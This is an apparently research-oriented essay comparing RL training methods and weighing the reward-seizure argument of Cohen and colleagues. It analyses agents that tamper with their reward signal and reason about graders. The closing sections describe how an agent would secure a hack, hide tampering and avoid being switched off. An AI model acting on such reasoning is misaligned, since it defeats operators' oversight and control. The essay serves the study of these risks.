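where $A_t$ is the advantage and "clip" keeps the ratio within the stated limits. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10. Once updates have raised it to 0.12, a further rise earns nothing more from this batch. In tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with this setting averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty on large changes, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the policy far worse than random.

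*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which keeps the clipping but takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same question. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The four answers about primes had rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each of the others' about −0.58. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question and raised the score of a model with seven billion weights on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

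GRPO discards the absolute size of the rewards. Rewards of 10, 0, 0 and 10 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1, and so do rewards of 101, 100, 100 and 101. When the answers in a group all succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the only gradient then comes from the KL term, an optional penalty that keeps the network close to an earlier copy of itself. If a hijacked grader gave every answer full marks, GRPO would therefore reinforce none of them, although a permanent reward of 1 would be optimal for a planner that maximizes observed reward.

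Recent papers describe PPO, GRPO and their variants as standard practice for training language models. *MM-Doc-R1* (2026) calls PPO the earliest and most widely adopted method and reports that GRPO is gaining ground. By July 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption from Contaminated Retrieval* (2026) was calling GRPO "a new mainstream paradigm". *APPO* (2026) lists further variants, including one each from the Chinese developers ByteDance and MiniMax. Lambert finds that the policy-gradient algorithms he covers share the same basic gradient but differ in how they estimate advantages and limit the size of updates. None of these differences puts reward into the policy's input. These sources are mostly from academic groups and companies that publish their methods, so they are weaker evidence about the leading closed models.

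### The value network

PPO gets its baseline from a value network, or critic. Engineers train it to predict the return from any point in an episode by penalizing the squared difference between its prediction and the return that followed. For example, it might predict 0.5 at the start of an answer about primes, 0.9 once the policy has listed all eight primes correctly, and 0.1 if the policy has listed 9 among them. PPO can then credit the tokens that raised the prediction, which GRPO cannot do when it has only one reward per answer.

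The value network predicts return, which makes it the part of this system most like the predictive half of a planner. AIXI uses its predictions to choose actions, but PPO's policy picks tokens without using the value network's predictions, and the training program uses them only to scale its updates. Training also does not push the value network towards high reward, since it scores equally well for correctly predicting a return of 0 or a return of 1.

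The policy and the value function are sometimes not fully separate. Schulman and colleagues allow them to share part of a network, so learning to predict return also changes features that the policy uses to act, though they kept the two apart in their robotics comparison. With language models, the value network is typically a separate copy, often as large as the policy, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). GRPO's designers dropped the value network largely to save memory and computation. Some newer methods still have one, such as VAPO, which *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a value-based extension of PPO.

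Producing an answer requires only the policy, so developers normally discard the value network after training. Value-guided sampling, which Lambert lists among the ways to use more computation on an answer, is an exception. It uses a value model to help choose between possible continuations while the system is in use. Such a system compares options by predicted return, and in that respect it resembles the planner more than a PPO policy does.

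### The toy case under gradient training

The ten-step planner seized its reward at once, because seizing and protecting it earns 6.4 on average and working earns 6. Suppose that a policy trained with REINFORCE faces the same two options, and that the rewards go only to the training program. The policy has one adjustable weight $\theta$, its preference for seizing, and it seizes with probability

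$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

Williams analyses units of exactly this type. The expected return is $6(1-p) + 6.4p$, or $6 + 0.4p$. Since $dp/d\theta = p(1-p)$, the expected gradient on the preference is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = 0.4\, p(1-p)$$

If the policy initially seizes with probability one in a million, the gradient averaged over all possible episodes is about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. But training uses batches, and a batch of 1,000 episodes has only about a 0.1% chance of containing a seizing episode. In every other batch, all the episodes return 6, so all the advantages are zero and the weight does not change.

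When a seizing episode does occur, it may weaken the preference for seizing. Seizing with protection returns 8 if the operators miss their one chance to intervene, and 0 if they take it, which happens a fifth of the time. Against a baseline of 6, the advantage is either +2 or −6, so the first seizing episode has a one-in-five chance of making seizing less likely. The planner avoids this risk because it calculates the average return, 6.4, without having to try seizing.

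The learner's starting disposition matters a lot. In the last column of this table, the learning rate is 1 and the training program gets the exact expected gradient at every update, which favors the learner.

| Initial chance of seizing | Expected gradient | Chance that 1,000 episodes include a seizure | Updates until it seizes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000004 | 0.1% | about 2.5 million |
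| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0004 | 63% | about 2,500 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.036 | nearly 100% | about 34 |

A larger reward for seizure does not make the learner more likely to try it for the first time. Over 100 steps, the gap in reward between the two plans is 46 times as large as over ten, and so is the gradient, but the chance that a batch of 1,000 episodes contains a seizure is still 0.1%. The planner needs only an accurate model of its situation to find the better plan, whereas the learner must try it by chance or already be disposed to it.

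Both routes are possible. A run with a million batches of this size would contain about a thousand seizing episodes. In real networks, unlike the one-weight policy, the same weights serve many behaviours, so reinforcing one behaviour can make another more likely even if the second has never occurred in training. A language model that has learned to cheat on small tests might start with a chance of seizing its grader much higher than one in a million, though the toy case doesn't show that it would.

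### Selection instead of incentive

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), a post by Ringer on the forum LessWrong that largely restates an argument by Alex Turner, says reinforcement learning should be viewed "through the lens of selection, not the lens of incentivisation". In Ringer's account of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model acts, then a separate process scores the episode and changes the model's parameters. Ringer therefore objects to the comparison people often make with a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits, since the model never gets a biscuit.

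Ringer asks readers to imagine, purely for illustration, that the model is conscious. It wakes in an environment with no memories, takes some actions and loses consciousness. Then it wakes again with no memories, its mind slightly changed so that it takes some actions more readily. It never experiences a reward. Ringer replaces the biscuit story with one in which someone asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, although nobody has ever fed one a biscuit.

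Gradient descent changes a network more directly than breeding changes dogs. A breeder can select for sitting without knowing how genes affect it, but has to wait for useful variation to appear. The training program calculates how each weight affects the probability of the actions it has sampled, then adjusts all the weights of a single network accordingly. A closer analogy would be a surgeon who records a dog's brain activity while it sits, then adjusts the connections that contributed. In both analogies, the dog is changed without being given a biscuit. The program differentiates the policy but treats the reward as a black box, as the breeder does. The difference is speed, since a single successful episode can adjust billions of weights in a useful direction without waiting for a lucky mutation.

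A familiar worry is that models trained on human approval will become deceptive, because they pursue reward and people can be fooled into giving it. Ringer splits this into two mechanisms. In the first, people mistakenly approve of deceptive answers, and training makes such answers more common whether or not the model has any goal. In the second, training happens to produce a model that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with reward, and deception serves that goal. The toy learner fits the first mechanism. It comes to seize more often because seizing episodes scored well, and it has no representation of the score.

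Ringer goes further and calls it obvious that a learned goal will not be "get more reward", because the model does not see the reward. That conclusion does not follow from how training works. A network cannot respond directly to a number that is missing from its input, but people pursue things they have never observed directly, such as a good reputation after death. A network could in principle form an idea of its grader from other information. If it reasons about the grader on the way to a correct answer, GRPO gives those tokens a positive advantage along with all the others.

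### What the policy can still find out

A "training-only" reward is used to update the network and is not shown to the policy. The policy may still observe other information from which it could work out the reward.

In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to write a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. The grader runs three tests, one of which checks that the tenth number is 55, and gives a reward of 1 if all three pass. If the prompt includes those tests, a capable policy can predict its reward before it submits anything. If the policy can also run the tests, it can learn almost exactly what the grader will record. A prompt may also contain the marking criteria in plain words, and a coding agent may be able to open the file that contains the grader's code.

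The office robot with the basement log is in a similar position, since its camera may show the supervisor reaching for her button.

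## Systems in which reward is partly visible to the policy

AIXI receives its reward as input and chooses actions by predicting future reward. A language model trained with GRPO normally does neither. Some existing systems have only one of these properties, and they help show which one the ten-step planner needed to seize its reward.

Listing what a policy network receives before it acts is enough to show whether reward is part of its input. Whether a system compares predicted rewards depends on how it picks an action. The ten-step planner compared predicted rewards, but the program that runs an ordinary policy network has no step that does this.

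| | Compares actions by predicted reward | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward is in the input** | AIXI | RL², Decision Transformer |
| **Reward is not in the input** | MuZero | A network trained with PPO |

The table classifies systems by their design. Training may put further abilities into a network's weights, including some form of planning.

Tampering also depends on whether the system can change the reward it observes without doing the task. A robot that can reach its own radio receiver can do this, but a program that can only choose moves in a simulated maze cannot, unless the simulator has a bug.

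### A network that learns from its last reward

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describe almost the same design. Both use a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called its hidden state from each step to the next as working memory. At each step the RL² network receives the environment's current state, its last action, the reward for that action and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It then outputs probabilities for its next action.

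The same reward also goes to an ordinary training algorithm. Duan and colleagues maximize the total reward over a trial, which consists of several episodes of one task. The hidden state carries over between episodes, but the program resets it before the next trial, which brings a new task. The network therefore has to use the early rewards to work out which task it faces, since it cannot succeed by memorizing one routine. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody has to program the network to explore, because finding out early how a task works brings more reward later in the trial.

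The simplest test is a bandit problem, a row of levers that each give a reward of 1 with some fixed, unknown probability. Duan and colleagues drew new probabilities for every trial. With five levers and 100 pulls, pulling at random earned 49.9 on average, and a player who knew the best lever from the start would average about 83. RL² earned 78.7, against 78.3 for the Gittins index, a classical method designed for such problems. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, RL² earned only 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index's choices, it did about as well as the index, so the shortfall came from the training algorithm.

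In small mazes with a hidden target, successful runs with this design took 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second, when the network could use what it had found in the first. Occasionally it did not retain the target's location and searched again.

Wang and colleagues trained their network on 20,000 two-lever problems and then froze its weights, so all of its learning on new problems took place in its hidden state. It still beat two standard bandit algorithms on those problems, though not the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from its input and left the last action and the step number, performance fell to chance on every bandit task. Without the reward as input, the design belongs in the same cell of the table as PPO. A policy in that cell cannot solve these problems because only the reward shows which lever is better.

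The office robot with the radio link could discover its supervisor's preference for clean windows in the same way. A network that plays almost as well as the Gittins index probably keeps something like a running estimate of how much reward each lever gives, and may compare those estimates, though no engineer programmed it to. Wang and colleagues call the learned procedure a full-fledged reinforcement learning algorithm in its own right. In these experiments the network could not tamper with its reward, since neither pulling levers nor moving through the maze could change the program that computed it.

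### A network that receives a target

Decision Transformer, a design from 2021, also has a reward number in its input, but the number describes the future. Training starts from a file of recorded episodes, which other agents may have produced. For each step, a program adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the episode at step $H$, a sum known as the return-to-go:

$$\mathrm{rtg}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_H$$

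The network reads an alternating sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions, and learns to predict the recorded action at each step. This training does not push it to get more reward. If an episode went badly, the network is still trained to predict the bad actions in it.

When the network is in use, nobody knows the future rewards, so an operator supplies a target. Each reward is then subtracted from it, so if the target is 10 and the first step earns 3, the next input is 7. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal result as a family of policies, one for each target. The network should play like the recorded agents that earned the target amount, so it should play badly when given a target of 2. Operators generally want the best play available, and according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) they usually set the initial target above the highest return theoretically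 possible.

The post *Decision Transformer Interpretability* examines a one-layer Decision Transformer in a simple grid world and reports that it learned several distinct behaviours, triggered by particular combinations of target and observation. The quality of the recorded behaviour used for training limits what a high target can achieve. In one comparison on simulated control tasks, a Decision Transformer trained only on random behaviour reached about 4% of the performance it reached with data that included expert behaviour.

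In the comments on the post about selection and incentives, Ringer agrees that Decision Transformers "get" reward, because it is explicitly an input, but classes them as generative models rather than systems that "want" it. Their response to low targets supports this classification. A reward maximizer given a target of 2 would still take 10 if it could, whereas an ideal Decision Transformer would stop at about 2.

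A Decision Transformer takes as input the reward it has left to earn, and its actions can change that number. Suppose the target is 10 and the network causes its sensor to report a false reward of 10. The remaining target drops to 0, and the network then imitates agents that earned no further reward. It has no preference for one value of this input over another, so it has no incentive to forge the reward or protect a forgery.

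A policy that is given a target reward could still seize its reward by imitating past episodes. Suppose it is trained on a file of 1,000 episodes of the ten-step toy case. In 990 of them, the agent worked and earned 6. In the other ten, it tampered and then protected itself, earning 8 in eight episodes and 0 in the two where the operators stopped it. If an operator sets a target of 8, a network that fits the file perfectly will tamper, because every episode that earned 8 begins with tampering.

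The network would tamper even where a reward maximizer would not. Suppose the operators had stopped nine of the ten attempts. Tampering would then earn 0.8 on average, so a reward maximizer would choose to work for 6. But the one successful attempt would still be the only episode in the records with a return of 8, and the network would copy it when asked for that return. Ringer is right that the network need not have reward as a goal, but an operator who always demands the highest return can still get reward-seizing behaviour from it if the records contain examples.

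### A planner that never receives its reward

DeepMind's MuZero has the opposite combination. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) lists MuZero's inputs, which do not include past rewards. For an Atari game, it receives the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions. For Go, it receives the last eight board positions.

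The first part of MuZero's network turns this input into a hidden state. A second part takes the hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward for that action. A third part predicts which actions look promising and the value of the position, meaning the return from there on. Training requires only that the predictions of reward, value and good actions be accurate, so the hidden states don't have to resemble the real game. The recorded rewards are used as the correct answers for the reward predictions.

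To choose an action, MuZero tries out sequences of actions inside this learned model, 50 times per decision in Atari and 800 times in board games. It scores a sequence of $l$ actions as

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r_l + \gamma^l v_l$$

where each $r$ is a predicted reward, $v_l$ is the predicted value at the end of the sequence and $\gamma$ is the discount, which is 0.997 in Atari. If the model predicts rewards of 0, 10 and 0 and then a value of 50, the sequence scores about 59.5. The search averages these scores for each action. It spends more of its effort on actions with high averages, with a bonus for promising actions it has seldom tried, and the program favours the actions that the search visited most.

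This formula answers a question left open in Ringer's discussion. Ringer thought that MuZero's search favours plans that its value function scores highly, rather than plans that get high reward. Another participant could not remember whether the search used predicted rewards, but thought that if it did, it would be fair to say that the whole system "wants" reward. The search does use them in any game that awards points during play. Board games have no intermediate rewards, so there the score is just the value term and Ringer's description fits.

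MuZero reached a median score of 2,041% of a human tester's level on 57 Atari games. The previous best system, R2D2, which does not plan, reached 1,921%. MuZero also matched the strongest existing program at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. A system can evidently plan towards reward without receiving reward as an input.

In the toy case, a system like MuZero would therefore seize its reward if its model predicted the consequences correctly, which depends on its training data. If no recorded episode included a seizure, training would never have compared the predicted reward for seizing with the actual reward, so the prediction could be too low or too high. Once the data contained enough seizures for the model to predict a reward of 1 per step afterwards, the search could find the seizure plan, worth 6.4, and choose it over working, worth 6. In the same situation, REINFORCE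 had to move its policy towards seizing one update at a time.

MuZero receives no reward number that its actions could change, except the copy of the score shown on many Atari screens. If someone cut off or forged the reward signal after training, MuZero would search exactly as before, because its predictions come from its weights.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested the trained system on Atari with a single simulation per decision, so the policy network alone chose each move. It still performed well, and they suggest the network had absorbed the benefits of the search. A network that neither receives nor predicts reward when it acts can therefore carry out plans that a reward-predicting search found during training.

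### Language models shown their scores

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model improves as a reinforcement learner does when its prompt includes scores for its earlier answers. They call this process in-context reinforcement learning. In each round, the model receives the task, an instruction and its earlier answers, with a number labelled "Reward" beside each scored answer or step. In the main version, the instruction alternates between asking for an answer unlike the earlier ones and asking for the best answer in light of those with the highest scores. The weights stay fixed, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but Song and colleagues do no training of their own beforehand.

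One task was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, attempted 100 puzzles. A second copy of the model, with a different prompt, supplied the scores, rating each step from 0 to 3 by how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. A separate program checked the arithmetic, but its results never entered the prompt. In a single attempt with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model solved 6% of the puzzles. The table shows the share it had solved at least once after 50 attempts.

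| Method | What the model receives between attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Nothing | 49% |
| Self-Refine | Its own written criticism | 47% |
| Reflexion | Its own written reflections, based on the scores | 44% |
| In-context reinforcement learning | Its earlier answers and their scores | 90% |

When Song and colleagues let the model choose whether to explore or build on its best answers, it solved 84%. In a creative writing task, an automated judge preferred the texts written with scores to Reflexion's in 59% of comparisons and to Best-of-N's in 94%. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation with 30 science tasks, the method beat the alternatives by about 20% after enough attempts.

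The gains in competition mathematics were less consistent. Qwen3-32B, an open model, solved 46.7% of problems from the AIME, an American competition, against 43.3% with Self-Refine. The difference is one problem in thirty. With the model's longer reasoning mode on, Self-Refine scored higher, at 83.3% against 80.0%.

Song and colleagues tested whether the scores themselves mattered by setting them all to zero in one version and, in another, removing them and asking only for a different answer each time. They report that performance drops when the reward is absent, and that the version without scores did significantly worse than the full method even when they counted only its best answer so far. Variety alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. In another test, the model had to write the abstracts of research papers that appeared after its training data ended, with scores as its only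 feedback. The overlap between its abstracts and the real ones kept rising over 200 rounds, while Best-of-N and Reflexion levelled off early. The model could hardly have remembered those abstracts, so the scores must have supplied information.

Song and colleagues also examined Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the components that determine how much weight the network gives to each earlier piece of text. In 597 of 2,048 heads (29%), attention to an earlier answer correlated with that answer's score, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence, because high-scoring answers also tend to be better written, and the heads may be responding to the writing rather than the score.

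The paper concludes that language models can maximize a reward signal while in use. The experiments support this insofar as the model used the reward numbers to find higher-scoring answers. But the prompt usually told it to build on high-scoring answers, so it may have been following an instruction. The paper also notes that in earlier studies of bandit problems, language models often needed special help and still did worse than standard algorithms.

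The tasks differ in whether the model's actions can change its score by another route. In ScienceWorld, the simulator computes the reward, and the model can influence it only through its experiments. In the Game of 24 and the writing task, a language model rates the answer, so an answer could in principle earn a high rating by misleading the judge. In the Game of 24, however, the arithmetic check shows that the model did find many more real solutions.

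### Setting the number against the task

In all these experiments, a higher number normally went with better performance on the task. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) proposes a test that separates the two. A researcher trains an agent that observes its previous reward, then alters the displayed reward at test time and measures whether the agent keeps pursuing the original reward or switches to the new one. The agent needs memory to track its rewards over many steps. Hubinger suggests comparing it with an agent that never sees reward and one that sees in advance what reward each action would bring.

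Hubinger expects an agent whose goal was stored in its weights during training either to keep pursuing the original reward or to do badly on both the original reward and the new one. If the agent instead learned in training to read its goal from the displayed number, it should do badly on the original reward and well on the new one.

One reader responded that "RL agent" can mean either any policy trained by reinforcement learning or an agent that, like AIXI, maximizes the reward it receives. The reader suggested that a policy without access to its rewards during training seems less likely to become a reward maximizer. Hubinger agreed that "reward-maximizer" was the better name for an agent like AIXI, and considered it a mistake to assume that reinforcement learning always produces one.

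Judging from the bandit experiments, the result of Hubinger's test probably depends on whether the displayed reward was useful to the network during training. Suppose one lever gives a reward with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and somebody reverses the display so that every 1 appears as 0 and every 0 as 1. A network trained as Wang and colleagues describe would presumably settle on the worse lever, because the display would show a 1 for that lever nine times in ten. In a single fixed task where the camera image already shows what to do, training gives a network much less reason to use the displayed reward, so it may ignore a change to it.

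*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post about an OpenAI language model at several stages of its training, describes a similar conflict. The prompt contains a direct instruction and a hint that the grader rewards an odd number instead. The model followed the hint more often late in reinforcement learning than early on. It followed the hint when the field containing it had a name such as "reward" or "score", but not when the name was "cost" or "loss", so it was not simply obeying any conspicuous hint. This comes close to what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. But the hint describes how the grader works, while Hubinger's agent would see the rewards themselves.

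An agent that follows a falsified number may still have no tendency to falsify one. The network choosing between the bandit levers could use the display only as evidence about which lever is better. Testing for tampering requires another lever that does nothing useful but makes the display show 1.

The effect of training with a lever that alters the reward signal depends on where the lever acts. In RL², a single reward signal splits into two branches, one to the network's input and one to the training algorithm. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step and the training algorithm uses 0.6 as its baseline. If the lever alters only the branch to the network, the network receives 1 but the training algorithm records 0. The advantage is −0.6, so training makes the network pull the lever less often. If the lever acts before the split, both receive 1, the advantage is +0.4, and training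 makes the network pull the lever more often. If a network never encountered such a lever in training, what it does on first finding one depends on how it generalizes.

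## What the reward-seizure argument assumes, premise by premise

The RL² network had to see its reward because nothing else in its input showed which lever was better. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), the fullest statement of the reward-seizure argument, begins with an agent in the same position, an idealized one whose observations inform it about its goal. The paper finds that this agent can never tell a message from the thing the message refers to. People may send it a large reward because something about the world satisfies them, and leave it to work out what that was. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

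### A box, a camera and a piece of paper

Cohen and Hutter begin by assuming away the difficulty of measuring what people want. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, they describe a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Nobody gives the agent a model of the world, so it must learn from experience how its actions affect the number.

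Because the box is always right, the problem can't be that someone chose the wrong thing to measure. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says he dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful specification would solve the problem. Even a perfect measure has to reach the agent through some physical device, and the agent may interfere with that device.

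Several models of reward fit the agent's experience. In the distal model, reward is the number the box displays, and in the proximal model, which is closer to the agent's own computation, it is the number the camera records. Other models use other points on the chain from the box to the agent, such as the number that travels down the wire behind the camera.

As long as the camera has a clear view, the two numbers are always equal. If an agent initially assigns the distal model a thousand times the probability of the proximal one, that ratio will be the same after a million steps, because every step fits both models equally well.

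To tell the models apart, the agent has to make the number the camera sees differ from the number on the box. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6, the proximal model predicts 1, and the agent receives 1. Say the agent allows a 1-in-10,000 chance of that result under the distal model, perhaps because of a misread digit. If the odds were 1,000 to 1 in favour of the distal model before the test, they are 10 to 1 against it afterwards. A second test with the same result makes them 100,000 to 1 against.

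This experiment could not have favoured the distal model. The agent's program treats whatever arrives from the camera as reward, so the reward was bound to match the number on the paper. The agent learns from the result which number it will receive in future, and an agent that maximizes that number needs to know nothing else. But an agent that wanted to find out what its designers meant by the number would learn nothing from the experiment, since they would have wired up the camera the same way whatever they meant.

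### The agent and the six assumptions

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay for a prize competition, Cohen defends the paper's six assumptions one at a time. They concern an agent that plans over the long term towards a goal in an environment it does not know in advance. The agent is also "sufficiently advanced", which he explains as able to take over the world if it wanted to.

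| | Assumption | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sufficiently advanced agent does "at least human-level hypothesis generation regarding the dynamics of the unknown environment" | Neutral as worded, but observed reward as Cohen intends it |
| 2 | An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty is "likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning" and to act rationally on that understanding | Only planning |
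| 3 | An advanced agent is "not likely to have a large inductive bias against" the proximal goal in favour of the distal one | Observed reward or other goal evidence |
| 4 | Experiments that would disentangle the two goals are possible, and cost little according to both | Observed reward or other goal evidence, while the agent acts |
| 5 | If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules an achievement out, "it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough action space" | Neutral |
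| 6 | Where a contest can be won at all, a sufficiently advanced agent will probably win it against a weaker opponent | Neutral |

None of the six assumptions states that the agent receives evidence about its goal, or that it picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Both are part of the definition of the agent, so the argument may not apply to an agent whose reward is used only in training, whether or not the six assumptions hold. One reader commented on Cohen's essay that they could follow the argument as far as interference with reward but did not see how a catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone.

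### Guessing where reward comes from

Cohen argues that advanced work requires human-level hypothesis generation. For example, an agent talking to a depressed patient could hardly do better than a human therapist unless it could guess at least as well what was causing the depression and what might relieve it.

This assumption seems to apply to any capable agent, whether or not it sees a reward. A language model could form excellent hypotheses about a patient with only text as input. A commenter on the essay therefore doubted that Cohen's critics had ever disputed the assumption. The commenter wrote that a monk may correctly predict that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, and refuse them because they would change what he cares about.

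Cohen replied that the assumption entails an agent that deliberately models the origin of its reward. He had written that the agent *will* generate hypotheses about the environment's dynamics, not merely that it could, and those dynamics include how the environment produces rewards. He regretted that the wording did not make this clear.

The monk, however, does model the origin of the reward and still declines it. Cohen answers that the agent's deeper motives don't matter. If it refines its idea of success according to the reward it observes, and then pursues success, it is optimizing reward whatever its ultimate reason. He compares this to predicting what would happen if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, which we can do without knowing his reasons. The comparison is fair for an agent that already pursues the reward, but not for the monk, who doesn't pursue it.

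MuZero doesn't fit this assumption well, because it plans using predicted rewards without receiving any. After training ends, it cannot update its model of where reward comes from, no matter how unusual its observations are.

### Deciding whether to find out

An agent that understands what it can gain and lose by learning will run a test only if the answer is worth having. In Cohen's example, an agent that thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than another, and cares only about its next five rewards, should not bother testing which is true.

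The numbers from the ten-step toy case show where the line falls. Suppose that work earns 0.6 per step, and that holding up the paper takes a whole step, during which the neglected box shows 0. If the distal model is right, the test costs 0.6. If the proximal model is right, the paper earns 1 at once and at every later step, a gain of 0.4 per step over work. For an agent that gives the proximal model probability $p$ and has $N$ steps left, the expected gain from testing is

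$$0.4\,N p - 0.6\,(1-p)$$

With five steps left, the test is worthwhile only if $p$ is above about 23%. With $p$ at 1%, it becomes worthwhile at 149 steps, and with $p$ at one in a billion, at about 1.5 billion. (This ignores anyone who might notice the paper and take it away.)

To weigh up a test in this way, an agent must be able to plan and have a sense of what it doesn't know. This does not in itself require reward as an input, since a robot that never observes reward can still sensibly decide to check a cupboard for window cleaner before walking to the shop.

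Cohen himself designed an agent that breaks this assumption. It considers many models of the world that fit its experience, judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst outcome for it, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. For any drastic new plan, some model predicts a poor outcome, so the agent avoids it. A quantilizer is another exception. It imitates a person, but only as they would act on, for example, their best day in ten.

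The second exception matters for language models because developers often train them with a penalty for straying from an earlier copy of the network, which learned by imitating human text. Cohen considers this penalty very similar to quantilization and thinks it could make the assumption false by accident, though he expects it to become much less useful once systems are generally better than people. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced systems that only imitate would likely not cause human extinction.

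Cohen concedes most about this assumption. In estimates that he deliberately biases towards optimism, he gives a 40% chance that it fails for at least 40% of the extremely advanced agents run by people who don't try to avoid his argument, and only a 10% chance that every such agent breaks at least one of the six assumptions. These figures are personal judgements, not based on data.

### Why the chess player is exempt

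Cohen concedes that a chess program would have an enormous inductive bias, a preference for some hypotheses over others before any evidence has come in. For an agent that has seen only chess positions, the simple hypothesis is that the world is a board and reward comes from winning. The proximal alternative has to include a planet, a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records who won. This is so much more complicated that a rational agent would spend no time on it. It is also unclear what experiment the agent could run, though it might try to use its pawn moves to send a message to the people watching.

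The weights in the AIXI formula, which halve with each extra bit of program length, give a rough idea of how large the bias must be. If the proximal model takes 20 bits more to describe than the distal one, it starts about a million times less likely. In the paper test above, an agent that took one step per second would still find the experiment worthwhile if it planned about 18 days ahead. With 40 extra bits, it would have to plan more than 50,000 years ahead.

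Cohen doubts that agents doing useful work in the wider world will have such a bias. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers can add the hypothesis that reward is what a camera sees with little extra complexity. He also expects developers to build many advanced agents on pretrained world models. Confining an agent to a small artificial world is useful today because people can find problems in it whose solutions matter outside. AlphaTensor, for example, searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. Cohen argues that a very advanced agent could find such problems itself, so its operators would have little reason to confine it.

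An interviewer asked whether designers could show the agent examples of paper in front of the camera and mark them as false rewards. Cohen answered that the mark has to reach the agent somehow, perhaps through a button. The proximal model then becomes "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which fits all the examples. But this makes the proximal model slightly longer, while the distal model stays the same. Cohen thought designers might be able to repeat this until the proximal model was too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would like to see people investigate it.

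The assumption refers to the physical implementation of "goal-informative percepts", so it presupposes that the agent has such percepts. Without them, the nearest equivalent of the proximal model would be that success consists of a number in the basement log. An agent with training-only reward cannot arrive at this model by explaining rewards it has observed, because it hasn't observed any. It could come to treat the log as its goal only if the updates to its weights produced that goal.

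### An experiment needs a visible result

An agent can learn from a test only if it can observe the result. Suppose the office robot whose reward goes to the basement presses the supervisor's button itself, and the log records a 1. The robot's camera shows its own arm on the button, but its input contains no reward before or after the press, so it can't use the test to refute the distal model.

The training algorithm may then make button-pressing more likely, and after a few weeks the robot may press the button all evening. This habit builds up slowly as presses are reinforced, like any other action that happens to be rewarded, but an onlooker could easily mistake it for the behaviour of an agent that had tested the two models and adopted the proximal one. If someone moved the button into a locked cabinet, a robot with only this habit would have no particular reason to look for the key.

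Cohen accepts that an agent which has stopped learning cannot run the experiment. He expects few developers to give up continual learning, because he thinks it will be extremely helpful, and in some settings critical, for advanced agents. Even with fixed weights, an RL² network keeps learning, so it could in principle observe the effect of a piece of paper. To rule out the experiment, developers would have to keep all evidence about the goal out of the agent's input while it acts.

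Short planning horizons also undermine the assumption, because a test takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world if it cares only about the next hour of reward. But he warns that if the agent could break the clock that ends the hour, the relevant question would be how long that takes.

### Why the agent doesn't stop at the paper

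An agent that has taped a piece of paper with a 1 on it over its camera can still plan, and all its plans now aim to keep anything from disturbing the paper. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares the agent to a heroin addict whose addiction does not dull its mind.

The argument assumes that people would interfere if the agent tampered with its reward. One interviewer suggested that the agent would find it easier to hack its own code than to take over the world, so it would do that first. Cohen replied that a hack alone is a poor plan for an agent that cares about the long run, because its operators would notice and switch it off the next day. The agent must also secure the hack, and it does best to leave no visible trace until it can. In the toy calculation, too, tampering was worthwhile only when combined with protection.

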